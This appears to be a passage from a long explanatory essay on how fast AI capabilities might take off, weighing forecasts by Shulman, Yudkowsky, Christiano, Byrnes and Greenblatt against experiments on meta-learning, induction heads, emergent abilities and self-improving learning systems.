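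A self-improving learner might be that new thing. Nobody has shown that learning has a threshold, but if someone did, the history of aeroplanes would hardly matter. While the mechanism is only a conjecture, it is reasonable to ask how often similar conjectures have turned out to be right.

#### The trend in AI itself

Shulman preferred to look at records of AI and computing. He said that hardware had improved quite continuously, that software had improved at a broadly similar pace without gaining ten years of progress in a single year, and that the measures large industries cared about had improved most smoothly. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he also said that a huge, sudden fall in models' errors on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, would count against his view. The fall would have to come from a single discovery much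 more important than the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and not from more computing power. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his own view, though he did not predict it for the next three years.

Yudkowsky also accepted that GPT-3 was noticeable evidence for Christiano, who had expected that simply making language models larger would work. But Yudkowsky warned that someone who bets on a trend gains a little each time it continues and loses much more when it breaks. Suppose gradualists give a trend a 95% chance of surviving each year and their opponents give it 80%. Each year the trend survives then favours the gradualists by a factor of about 1.19 (0.95 / 0.80). A break favours their opponents by a factor of four (0.20 / 0.05), which cancels about eight years of survival.

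Shulman expected some trends to change too. The relationship between computing power and models' errors had held while computing power grew by a factor of 100 million to a billion. That made him fairly confident it would hold for another factor of 100, but not for another factor of 10 billion.

### A threshold that people can see coming

AI Impacts argues specifically against a jump in returns, which is the kind of jump Gloor mainly suggested. If everyone knows that passing some level of performance will bring a large reward, people will spend heavily to reach it early, until the cost has used up most of the gain.

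The AI Impacts review gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second, when bullets from existing guns travel at 100. Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth $110 to its buyer, so that the fast gun would be worth $11,000. A manufacturer will start selling fast guns as soon as it can make them for less than that. If the first ones cost $10,000, buyers get $1.10 of value for each dollar, the same as before, even though the speed of the best gun has jumped fivefold. That value rises to $2.20 when the cost falls to $5,000, and to $11 when it falls to $1,000.

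AI Impacts did not know how well real cases support this theory. Nuclear weapons fit it fairly well, since according to Shulman the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

Suppose developers knew that AI would become a hundred times more valuable once it could reliably tell good books from bad. They would use expensive methods before a cheap one existed, perhaps paying experts to check the AI's reading or running a hundred copies of a mediocre model on each judgment. The first AI above the threshold would then be too expensive to change much, and its effects would grow as its cost fell.

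There are two problems with applying this to Gloor's idea. First, nobody knows where his threshold is, or whether there is one, and companies will not pay a hundred times the usual price to reach a level that may be worthless. Second, a learner that had just passed the threshold might, unlike a gun, find ways to cut its own running costs within weeks, so high cost could limit its effects for only a very short time.

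Developers can also copy software almost for free once they have paid to create it, so there could soon be a million copies of the first good learner. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer in a day, but most of those computers already have one that is nearly as good. Cheap copying can therefore make an existing jump much larger without causing one, and it would change little if slightly worse learners were already widespread.

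### A discovery at just the right moment

Shulman's most distinctive argument is that it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if someone suddenly discovered a crucial technique, with no weaker versions before it, just as AI was starting to speed up AI research. Gradualists and their opponents both expect that speedup at some point, and it could make progress very fast on its own.

Bensinger replied that there is only one event to explain. General intelligence, as he understands it, includes the ability to reason through long problems in any science, so an AI that gained it could do AI research for the same reason people can. Gloor could give the same reply, because an AI that had just learned how to learn could study AI research along with everything else.

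But the reply works only if AI is of little use to researchers before the discovery. If existing methods already let AI do a large part of the research, the speed-up will have started without the missing ingredient, which would have to be discovered separately. One reader asked Bensinger whether Shulman would be right if AGI came from larger versions of existing systems. Bensinger said he would still expect leaps, because steady improvement in a technology need not produce steady improvement in what it can do.

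The coincidence may also be more likely than it sounds. Suppose people make a discovery of this size once every 50 years on average, and the speed-up lasts two years. At the normal pace of research, the chance of at least one such discovery in two years is about 4%. If the speed-up fits 20 years' worth of research into those two years, the chance rises to about 33%. The extra research would also turn up weaker versions of the idea, perhaps only weeks before the strong one. Each step might then be modest relative to the research behind it, but the steps would follow too quickly for governments to react.

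Shulman thought gradual progress could still be fast. He expected weaker AI to create a great deal of economic value first, and broadly human-level AI to then lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year. In Davidson's continuous model, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, significantly superhuman AI arrives within a year of AI that can do every human job.

### How long AI takes to cross the human range

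AI Impacts argues that people differ enormously in skill, and that an AI will overtake the same person at different times in different tasks, so human level is not a line that AI will suddenly cross. If the range from beginner to champion is wide, AI should spend a long time inside it, and people should notice its progress before it surpasses the champions.

AI Impacts later reviewed several skills separately and estimated how long this took for each. The table lists its figures alongside two recent tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) contains very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%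 on it using tools.

| Skill or test | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human beginner | Better than the best human | About 49 years |
| Go | Human beginner | Better than the best human | More than 30 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | About 22 months |

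Chess and Go strongly support the gradualists. For decades, anyone could buy a program that beat beginners and lost to experts. The recent tests show that AI can now make comparable progress in a year or two, which leaves far less time to prepare.

The rows are not equivalent, though. Hardly anyone could solve a Tier 4 problem, so a score of 5% is far above a beginner's level. *Humanity's Last Exam* excluded questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low, and the later score was achieved with tools. Neither pair of scores shows whether the rise was smooth. If a developer released a model every two months, there would be seven releases in 14 months, and equal gains would be about 13 points per release.

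Christiano roughly estimated how long AI might take to progress from the level of an average person to that of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. He used running as a comparison. A half-marathon runner as rare as von Neumann would be about 50% faster than an average one. Cars took roughly eight years to raise the land speed record by that much, so if information technology improves ten times as fast as cars did, AI would need less than a year. Christiano thought the analogy was weak and noted that it seemed to undermine his own point.

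#### Why learning may be different

AI outscored experts on these tests even though it learns far less efficiently than they do. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, takes in about 210 million words by age 18. Ten trillion tokens is almost 50,000 times as much. A model trained on that much text could beat a professor in an exam and still need far more examples than a student to learn something new, so its scores are weak evidence of how close AI is to people at learning.

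The closest thing to a record of that skill is how much experience programs need to learn a task. In November 2021, Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, which reportedly learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames. He thought that the report, if true, plainly falsified Christiano's view in a part of AI where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. EfficientZero is a more relevant example than any exam score, but Atari games are simple and give constant feedback, so the program did not have to judge what was worth learning.

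By the time an AI matches people in that judgment, it will be far ahead of them in reading speed and memory. AI Impacts discusses the same problem for self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to use. People usually get such benefits earlier by combining their strengths with a machine's, as drivers do when they follow a computer's directions. But AI Impacts concedes that nobody can give a human driver a computer's speed. Search engines and summaries already give readers some of AI's speed, but a person still has to judge the results at a human pace. If judgment is holding AI back, raising that judgment to an ordinary human level could suddenly make thousands of years' worth of reading useful.

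Getting better at learning can also speed up later improvement, whereas a chess program that gains 50 rating points is no better at finding the next 50. Suppose the best human learners are four times as good as the worst, and that researchers need two years to double an AI's skill at learning. Without feedback, the AI crosses the human range in four years and takes another four to become four times as good as the best person. If each doubling halves the time needed for the next, the AI crosses the range in three years and becomes four times as good as the best person nine months later. The effect of feedback would therefore be much harder to notice during the crossing than afterwards.

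These examples assume that today's models are early versions of the AI that eventually learns well. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Byrnes says he expects powerful AI to be a qualitatively different next generation. If he is right, the weaker learners that gradualists expect would have to appear within that generation, and the steady progress of existing models would be poor evidence that they will do so.

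Learning ability also takes longer to test than chess skill. Testers can measure a chess program's strength in an afternoon, but they need six months to find out what an AI can do after six months of independent study. A developer that releases a model every two months would have released three more by then, so even a long series of slightly better learners might give less warning than the history of chess suggests.

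## Experiments on learning to learn in neural networks

Small neural networks can learn a simple task in a fraction of a second, which makes tests of learning much quicker. Researchers can train hundreds of them, change one thing at a time, and check whether the ability to learn appears abruptly or gradually. The learning in these experiments is much simpler than the self-directed study Gloor had in mind, but the experiments measure learning directly, unlike chess ratings and exam scores.

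### Two loops

Training a network to learn involves one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the network uses some examples of a new task to get better at it. In the outer loop, a training program runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures how well the network did, and adjusts the network so that the inner loop will work better next time.

The inner loop can change the network's weights. In a method called MAML, for example, the outer loop searches for starting weights that let the network learn a new task with a little ordinary training. The inner loop can also work in context, with the weights fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the examples in the prompt then act like temporary training data, and the weights store a general procedure for using them.

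Language models pick up in-context learning as a by-product of training to predict the next token. Every document has its own subject, names and style, so a model that learns from the start of a document will predict the rest of it better.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a task small enough to follow through both loops. Each task is a hidden rule that turns eight numbers into one:

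y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

The coefficients w₁ to w₈ define the rule. The network reads up to 16 examples of x and y from the same rule and predicts each y from the examples before it.

In the outer loop, the training program picks a rule at random from a fixed collection, generates new examples, measures the squared error of the network's predictions, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The standard run took 500,000 steps with 256 sequences of examples at each step, or 128 million sequences in all. In the inner loop, the researchers keep the weights fixed, show the network examples from a new rule, and check how good its predictions become.

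An invented example with one coefficient illustrates the two ways a network can do well in training. Suppose the collection contains only three rules, with coefficients −1, 0.5 and 3, and the new rule has a coefficient of 2. The network receives y = 2.1 for x = 1, then y = 3.8 for x = 2 and y = −2.2 for x = −1.

A network that has memorised the collection works out which of the three rules fits best. Its estimate of the coefficient is 2.93 after the first example and 3.00 after the second and third, so more evidence only makes it surer of a wrong answer. A network that has learned a general method can do what statisticians call ridge regression. If coefficients usually lie within about 1 of zero, and the noise has a variance of 0.25 as in the experiment, the formula is

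estimate = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25)

This gives 1.68, then 1.85, then 1.90. Nobody tells the network the formula. It has to find a procedure that gives similar answers.

### How many tasks a network needs

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of rules in the collection and kept total training constant. With up to about 64 rules, the networks behaved as if they had memorised the rules and did badly on new ones. With larger collections, their predictions moved smoothly towards those of ridge regression and eventually matched them on rules the networks had never seen.

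More training on each rule made the networks behave more like memorisers when the collection had between about 1,000 and 16,384 rules, but more like ridge regression when it had 32,768 or more. Raventós and colleagues inferred that the change would become a true step only with unlimited training on each rule. Several of the earlier models of thresholds also have a sharp dividing line in the long run but a gradual change after any fixed time.

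The threshold was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, probably because it had less capacity for memorising. Increasing a network's size can therefore delay the shift away from memorising, unless its developers also give it more varied tasks.

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) had already reported a similar change with images. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues turned one set of handwritten digits into thousands of tasks by scrambling the pixels differently for each task and shuffling the labels. A transformer read labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

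As the number of training tasks grew, the network's behaviour went through three phases. With few tasks, the network labelled familiar images correctly at once and gained nothing from further examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which of its familiar tasks it was doing. With at least 8,192 tasks, a large enough network could learn tasks it had never seen, including tasks made from pictures of clothing.

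Near the last of these changes, the outcome depended on chance. Kirsch and colleagues repeated the training from 32 random starting points for each number of tasks. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs ended in general learning and others in memorising, with almost none in between. With more tasks, every run ended in general learning. This pattern resembles Gloor's suggestion that the skill might be either present or absent.

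But the networks that had the skill were not very good learners. The table gives their accuracy on an image after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score 10%. Kirsch and colleagues trained the MAML network and the transformer only on tasks made from digits.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs of animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the 99 examples | 70% | 51% | 15% |
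| MAML | 54% | 48% | 17% |
| Transformer learning in context | 74% | 62% | 19% |

So a network could switch abruptly from memorising to learning and still end up only slightly better than a standard method.

The switch could also be gradual. In the basic version of the experiment, the network's error barely fell for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. Kirsch and colleagues removed this delay by using the same label order in part of each batch of training data. This gave the network something easy to memorise first, and it then moved smoothly from memorising to learning. Developers of large models routinely mix easy and hard material, so they may smooth out such transitions without noticing.

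#### Why the number of tasks matters

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off. A general method is simple, because one procedure covers every task. Memorising is more complicated, because the network has to store every task, but it predicts the training data better. Training favours simple strategies at first and accurate ones later. Their equation is

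η = γN¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and ΔK is how much more complicated memorising is. Training determines the constants γ and α, and a third constant affects ΔK. The network's behaviour is a mixture of the two strategies, and memorising's share is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵑ). That share rises from 12% to 88% as η goes from −2 to 2, so the change is quick but continuous.

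With only these three constants to adjust, the equation closely matched the networks' behaviour in three kinds of task. It also implies that adding tasks delays memorising, because there is more to store and less to gain from storing it. Contrary to Raventós and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their networks drifted slowly back towards memorising as training continued. If they are right, the threshold depends partly on how long the researchers kept training.

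A network trained on many tasks may still fail to learn new ones if the training tasks are too similar. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of regression rules and the range of directions they came from. Networks trained on many rules from a narrow range could learn new rules within that range but not outside it. When the range was widened to an angle of about 120 degrees, networks could also learn rules outside it, whatever their depth. Something similar could limit an AI that had practised learning only from textbooks and then had to learn from conflicting evidence.

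### A sudden change inside language models

The best-known abrupt change in learning occurs early in the training of language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers at many points in training for induction heads, small mechanisms that continue patterns. If a text has mentioned "Priya Raman" and "Priya" appears again, an induction head makes the model expect "Raman". This works for names and sequences the model has never seen before, so it is a simple form of learning from the prompt.

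The researchers measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the advantage at the 500th token rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training. The scale is logarithmic, so an advantage of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token, compared with less than 1.2 times before the change.

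Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models normally can't form them and never learned much in context, but they gained that ability when Olsson and colleagues changed the design to make induction heads possible. Removing the heads from small models eliminated much of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same time, and the researchers had only 15 snapshots of each large model's training.

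After the jump, the score stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training. By this measure, the new ability did not make the models better and better at learning. Olsson and colleagues warned that a flat score can miss some progress, because the models also kept improving at the 50th token, which made the same advantage harder to achieve.

#### Gradual causes of an abrupt change

An induction head has two main parts. One marks each token with the token that came before it, and the other uses these marks to find earlier places where the current token appeared. Each part is nearly useless without the other. If the benefit were the product of their strengths, both parts at 10% of full strength would give 1% of the full benefit, and both at 50% would give 25%.

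Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, worked out how two parts of a small transformer develop during training. They trained it on data from random processes in which each symbol depends on the one before it. Slight statistical patterns in the data strengthen both parts from the beginning. The network's error hardly changes while they grow, then falls steeply once both are strong enough to work together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also traced the sudden change to an interaction, but between three parts.

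This is useful evidence for both sides of the takeoff debate. The improvement in performance is abrupt, but someone who looked inside the network could predict it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method that used an earlier sign inside the network to predict when induction heads would appear in individual training runs. The method passed a blind test with criteria fixed in advance. The forecast depends on knowing which quantity to measure, as it did with Fermi's pile.

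The timing also depends on developers' choices. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that it shifts with the length of the texts and the number processed at once. In the simplified model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), the wait grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the wait. In Gibson and colleagues' simplified model, doubling the length less than doubles the wait.

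Many other abilities develop gradually. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) followed several through a single training run. Within about 1,000 steps, the model learned to distinguish sentences that differed in one morally or emotionally loaded word, but it was slow to learn grammar and distinctions that depended on several words. The paper suggests that abrupt learning occurs when a few words are enough to give the answer. If so, a sudden gain in judgment is less likely, because recognising a bad argument usually requires combining information from a whole page.

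Simple experiments can also exaggerate how suddenly networks learn. Networks trained only on a small arithmetic problem may rely on memorised answers for a long time, then suddenly develop an organised representation of numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models develop similar representations smoothly from the start of training, perhaps because their training data keeps presenting numbers in new contexts instead of repeating a fixed set of examples.

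### An ability that can fade

A network that has learned how to learn may later lose the ability. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each sequence showed eight labelled characters and then a ninth to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy its label from them. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise it.

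The researchers tested which method a network was using by giving it sequences with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so that only a network that used the examples could do better than chance. Earlier work had stopped training after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still strong. Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 million steps. In-context learning rose to a peak and then declined as memorised answers slowly replaced it, even though the error on the training data was still falling.

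Deeper networks did not reliably keep the ability for longer. More classes slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it also helped preserve the ability if the examples included the exact image the network had to label. Learning from the prompt then remained at least as good a strategy as memorising.

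Gibson and colleagues' experiment links this fading to the task thresholds. Networks trained on data from fewer than about 94 random processes went straight to memorising. At 94, some of 64 otherwise identical networks learned the general method quickly and others never did. With more processes, the networks learned the general method, but they are likely to lose it eventually unless the number exceeds roughly 7,000.

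The lower threshold of 94 processes depends on whether the network develops the general method or memorisation faster. The number of processes needed roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the development of the general method, and rose about tenfold when they made memorising easier by telling the network which process it was seeing. The threshold is therefore not a fixed level of ability above which a network becomes a learner.

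Gloor's attractor requires good learning habits to maintain themselves. In these experiments they do not, because the outer loop rewards accurate predictions and will replace learning with memory if memory predicts slightly better. An AI that chose its own reading might avoid this by always looking for unfamiliar problems, but it would need a reason to do so. A system rewarded for immediate results might choose problems it could already solve.

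### The dispute over emergent abilities

A separate dispute concerns jumps between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their argument that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the probability a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. The arithmetic is the same as for long plans. If a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, it scores 0.1% when it gets each token right half the time, 3% at 70% per token, and 35% at 90%.

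The argument is a good reason to doubt many reported jumps in ability, but a weaker reason to doubt jumps in what an ability achieves, which was Gloor's main concern. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so all-or-nothing scoring may be the right way to measure those results.

Some jumps also remain under smoother scores. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Adding the last necessary layer changes what the network can do, whatever the scoring method.

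*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that both sides overlook the role of chance in training. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each size of network from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

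A developer usually trains only one model of each size, and so could see a sudden jump even if the chance of acquiring an ability rises steadily with size. Suppose that chance is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. There is an 81% chance that the three models will show a single jump from failure to success, at either the medium or the large size.

Success in the experiment depended on the network's design as well as on luck. No network could do the longer sums unless it had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads (the parts that look back at earlier tokens) in each layer. The group of successful networks appeared abruptly at that point. Zhao and colleagues regard this as the minimum capacity for the task, and found that it was well below the capacity at which most runs succeeded.

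They found the same two groups with a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last layers in 80 different ways and trained it further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some models scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. The models near zero had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Much of the jump therefore came from learning how to answer, so it is weak evidence of how much the models knew. A version with three times as many weights scored around 25% or more every time.

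#### One missing part

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when such abilities appear. They used the Pythia models, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, and compared ten training runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. The ability appeared at a different time in each run, and on average earlier in larger models.

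When the ability arrived, the probability of the correct next number jumped between one saved copy of the network and the next, typically 1,000 training steps apart. The researchers took a copy from just before the jump and made some of its attention heads attend to the same tokens as they did after it. This gave the earlier copy most of the ability. The rest of the network was already good enough before the jump, but a few heads were not yet attending to the right tokens.

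This small example shows that a missing ingredient can release a great deal of existing ability in a language model, which is roughly what Gloor suggested for AI as a whole. But the ability was very narrow, and Baherwani and colleagues found that it depended on several heads working together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have observed sharp changes with continuous scores, on individual examples and inside networks. The review leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

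### From a training run to a released model

An abrupt change during training does not normally make one released model far better than the last. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the change came after only 1% or 2% of training, so every finished model had induction heads. Models of very different sizes also had about the same in-context learning score, so someone who compared only finished models with two or more layers would have seen no jump.

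For such a change to cause a jump between releases, one model would have to finish training just before it and the next just after it. That could happen with a skill that takes nearly all of a training run to develop. A jump would be more likely if developers greatly increased the amount or variety of training between two releases, because they might pass the threshold without training a model close to it. A company that doubled the number of tasks with each release would probably see the gradual change that Raventós and colleagues found.

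To cause a sudden jump in capability, the change would also need to affect many abilities at once. A language model learns thousands of small things abruptly, but at different times, so they add up to a smooth improvement. Induction heads are unusual because their formation causes a visible bump in the model's average error over all text. They are probably the best example so far of a sudden improvement in learning that affects almost everything a model does.

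Even so, their practical value grew gradually. Researchers had noticed in-context learning in GPT-2, but it attracted wide attention only with GPT-3, which could translate or do simple sums after a few examples in the prompt. A basic form of the ability had appeared suddenly and early in much smaller models, but better models gained more from it. Gloor's main suggestion is the reverse, that the skill improves gradually and its returns jump.

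These experiments don't refute Gloor's suggestion, because none of them gave a learner much time. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer was given 100 examples and Raventós and colleagues' networks were given 16, whereas Gloor's copies had 1,000 years in which a small difference in method could grow. To test whether such a difference grows, researchers need systems whose learning changes how they learn next.

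### Systems that improve their own learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An update rule determines how each experience changes the agent, and researchers have traditionally designed these rules by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a program could find replacements for the basic concepts in such rules.

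Five years later, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, used learning to learn to find a whole rule. They ran many agents in many simulated environments. The inner loop trained the agents with a candidate rule, and the outer loop used their combined experience to improve the rule. The final rule outperformed all existing rules, including the best human designs, on a standard set of Atari games. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the research, it also worked well on games not used to discover it, such as NetHack.

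A second rule was stronger still because it was discovered in a wider variety of environments. The project's web page, Google DeepMind's *disco rl*, concludes that automated methods may lead the design of such rules in future as data and computing power increase. But the first rule did not help to find the second. For the gains to compound, each discovered rule would have to make the search for the next one faster or more successful. The published comparisons test how well the rules perform on games, not whether they improve the search for new rules.

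*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, which gives a language model more control over its own training. The model writes "self-edits", which contain training examples and settings for updating its weights, and an outer loop rewards it for the self-edits that help. SEAL is closer to Gloor's idea than in-context learning is, because the improvements stay in the weights and the model gets better at choosing what to learn from.

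The researchers tested a small Llama model on puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. They trained the model on 11 puzzles and tested it on eight others, with five self-edits for each. Without an update, it solved none of the eight. Self-edits by the original model led to a correct answer 20% of the time (8 of 40), and those by the trained model did so 72.5% of the time (29 of 40). The researchers had chosen puzzles that this model could solve with the best possible settings, and the trained model still did worse than it could have with those settings.

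So the model became much better at writing useful updates. But the test applied each self-edit separately to the same model, with no update building on an earlier one, so the 72.5% is a large one-off gain. To test for compounding, researchers would have to let the updates accumulate and measure whether each round of training improved the model's self-edits by more than the round before. If the improvements shrank each round, the process would level off even though the model was helping to train itself.

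People still design much of the self-editing process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a successor to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data, changes how the model works through a problem, or rebuilds the software around the model. With so many possibilities, good self-edits are hard to construct and test. In practice, both SEAL and its successor let the model write only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure then updates the weights. The task is also fixed, so the model never has to decide what is worth learning.

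## Forecasts of a new kind of learner

In all these experiments, people designed the networks and most of their training. Steven Byrnes, who uses neuroscience to study AI safety, expects the big leap in learning to come from a design that nobody has found yet. He made this forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), where "foom" is slang for an extremely fast takeoff. Gloor suggested something similar, but Byrnes is much more confident.

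### An algorithm still to be found

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core and that language models lack it. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to physics. He adds that the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and he makes much the same argument as Yudkowsky from the comparison with chimpanzees. Nobody knows how the cortex works, and Byrnes says the existing theories contradict one another and have led only to toy simulations.

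Like Gloor, he puts more weight on a mind's ability to learn than on what it already knows. If nobody had taught his imagined AI about cryptocurrency, it would spend a day reading and trying out code, which might feel like months or years to it, and would then understand the subject better than any human expert. People already do something similar, but more slowly. Someone controlling an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without any change to the design of their brain.

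Byrnes guesses that once this new kind of AI does anything clearly impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in practically every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He estimates that the calendar time will be at most roughly two years, enough for fifteen researchers to do 30 person-years of work. His lower limit is zero, because a single training run might produce superintelligence.

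He also expects training to need a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in that year, using about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new AI would need about 2 × 10²². An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them at full speed would finish in about 23 days. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that.

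None of this requires an AI that improves itself. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI doing AI research, because an AI excellent at research would already have the general ability that matters. Self-improvement would only shorten a period that was short anyway.

Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before the AI impresses anyone, with little work left after that, mainly because he believes the core of intelligence is fairly simple. He also argues that the new AI would not learn mainly by imitation. A language model gets most of its ability from copying human text, which makes it useful early but gives it no clear way past existing human knowledge. Byrnes's imagined AI would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did in Go, and he expects that whatever got it there would carry it further. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical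 language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

He adds that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they will have 100,000 papers on its details to consult whenever they get stuck. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang". It is similar to Gloor's culture overhang, but narrower, and human researchers would be the ones to exploit it.

### Whether the last steps would be quick

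Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued for a slower takeoff in a reply to Byrnes. Like Christiano, he expects weaker versions of any new design to come first, and he thinks developers would probably combine them with language models. He expects someone to use a large cluster of chips to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's chip.

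Byrnes's figures make this plausible. An early version of his algorithm that was a thousand times less efficient would need about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as GPT-4. Several companies could easily afford that, if they knew the algorithm was worth trying. Greenblatt thinks closing this kind of efficiency gap would be the slow part. A thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years if researchers made the algorithm three times as efficient every year, or three years if they made it ten times as efficient every year.

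He also said that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. He estimated that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers needed many years to develop that core into today's systems.

Greenblatt used Go to estimate how much more computing power it takes to get from the level of a skilled human to that of a strongly superhuman program. He put the skilled human at 2 standard deviations above the median player and the program at 7.5. Each tenfold increase in computing power seemed to raise AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations, so he thought closing the gap would take 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, he expected a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. At that rate, closing the same gap would take about 38,000 times as much computing power.

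These multiples do not translate directly into time. According to Greenblatt, between the 15th and 40th hours of a training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat better than the best. A developer with enough spare chips could therefore take a system across a wide range of ability in a day.

The two also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt thought that almost any design could learn partly by imitating people, which would make it useful sooner and smooth out the takeoff. Byrnes answered with the example of Alice, who asks Bob what he means when he says something that puzzles her. He thought a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would probably hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replied that imitation in language models is often subtler than this,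 since training on random computer code makes them better at many other things.

Byrnes then compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Those programs were fairly good, and then a new method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison favours a slower transition. If language models are like those programs, they will automate a substantial part of human work before the new design arrives, and the new design will need a year or two and enormous computing power to beat the best humans.

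Another participant in the discussion questioned the size of the final step. Evolution works by small changes that each help, so the brain's algorithm might contain, say, 20 innovations. Researchers might find 12 of them, get an AI that is impressive but either expensive or no better than an unskilled person, and then need many years to find the other eight. Byrnes replied that an AI without all the essential parts would not impress anyone, because it would do nothing that language models couldn't already do. A third participant added that people copying a finished design may not follow the order in which it evolved. Someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

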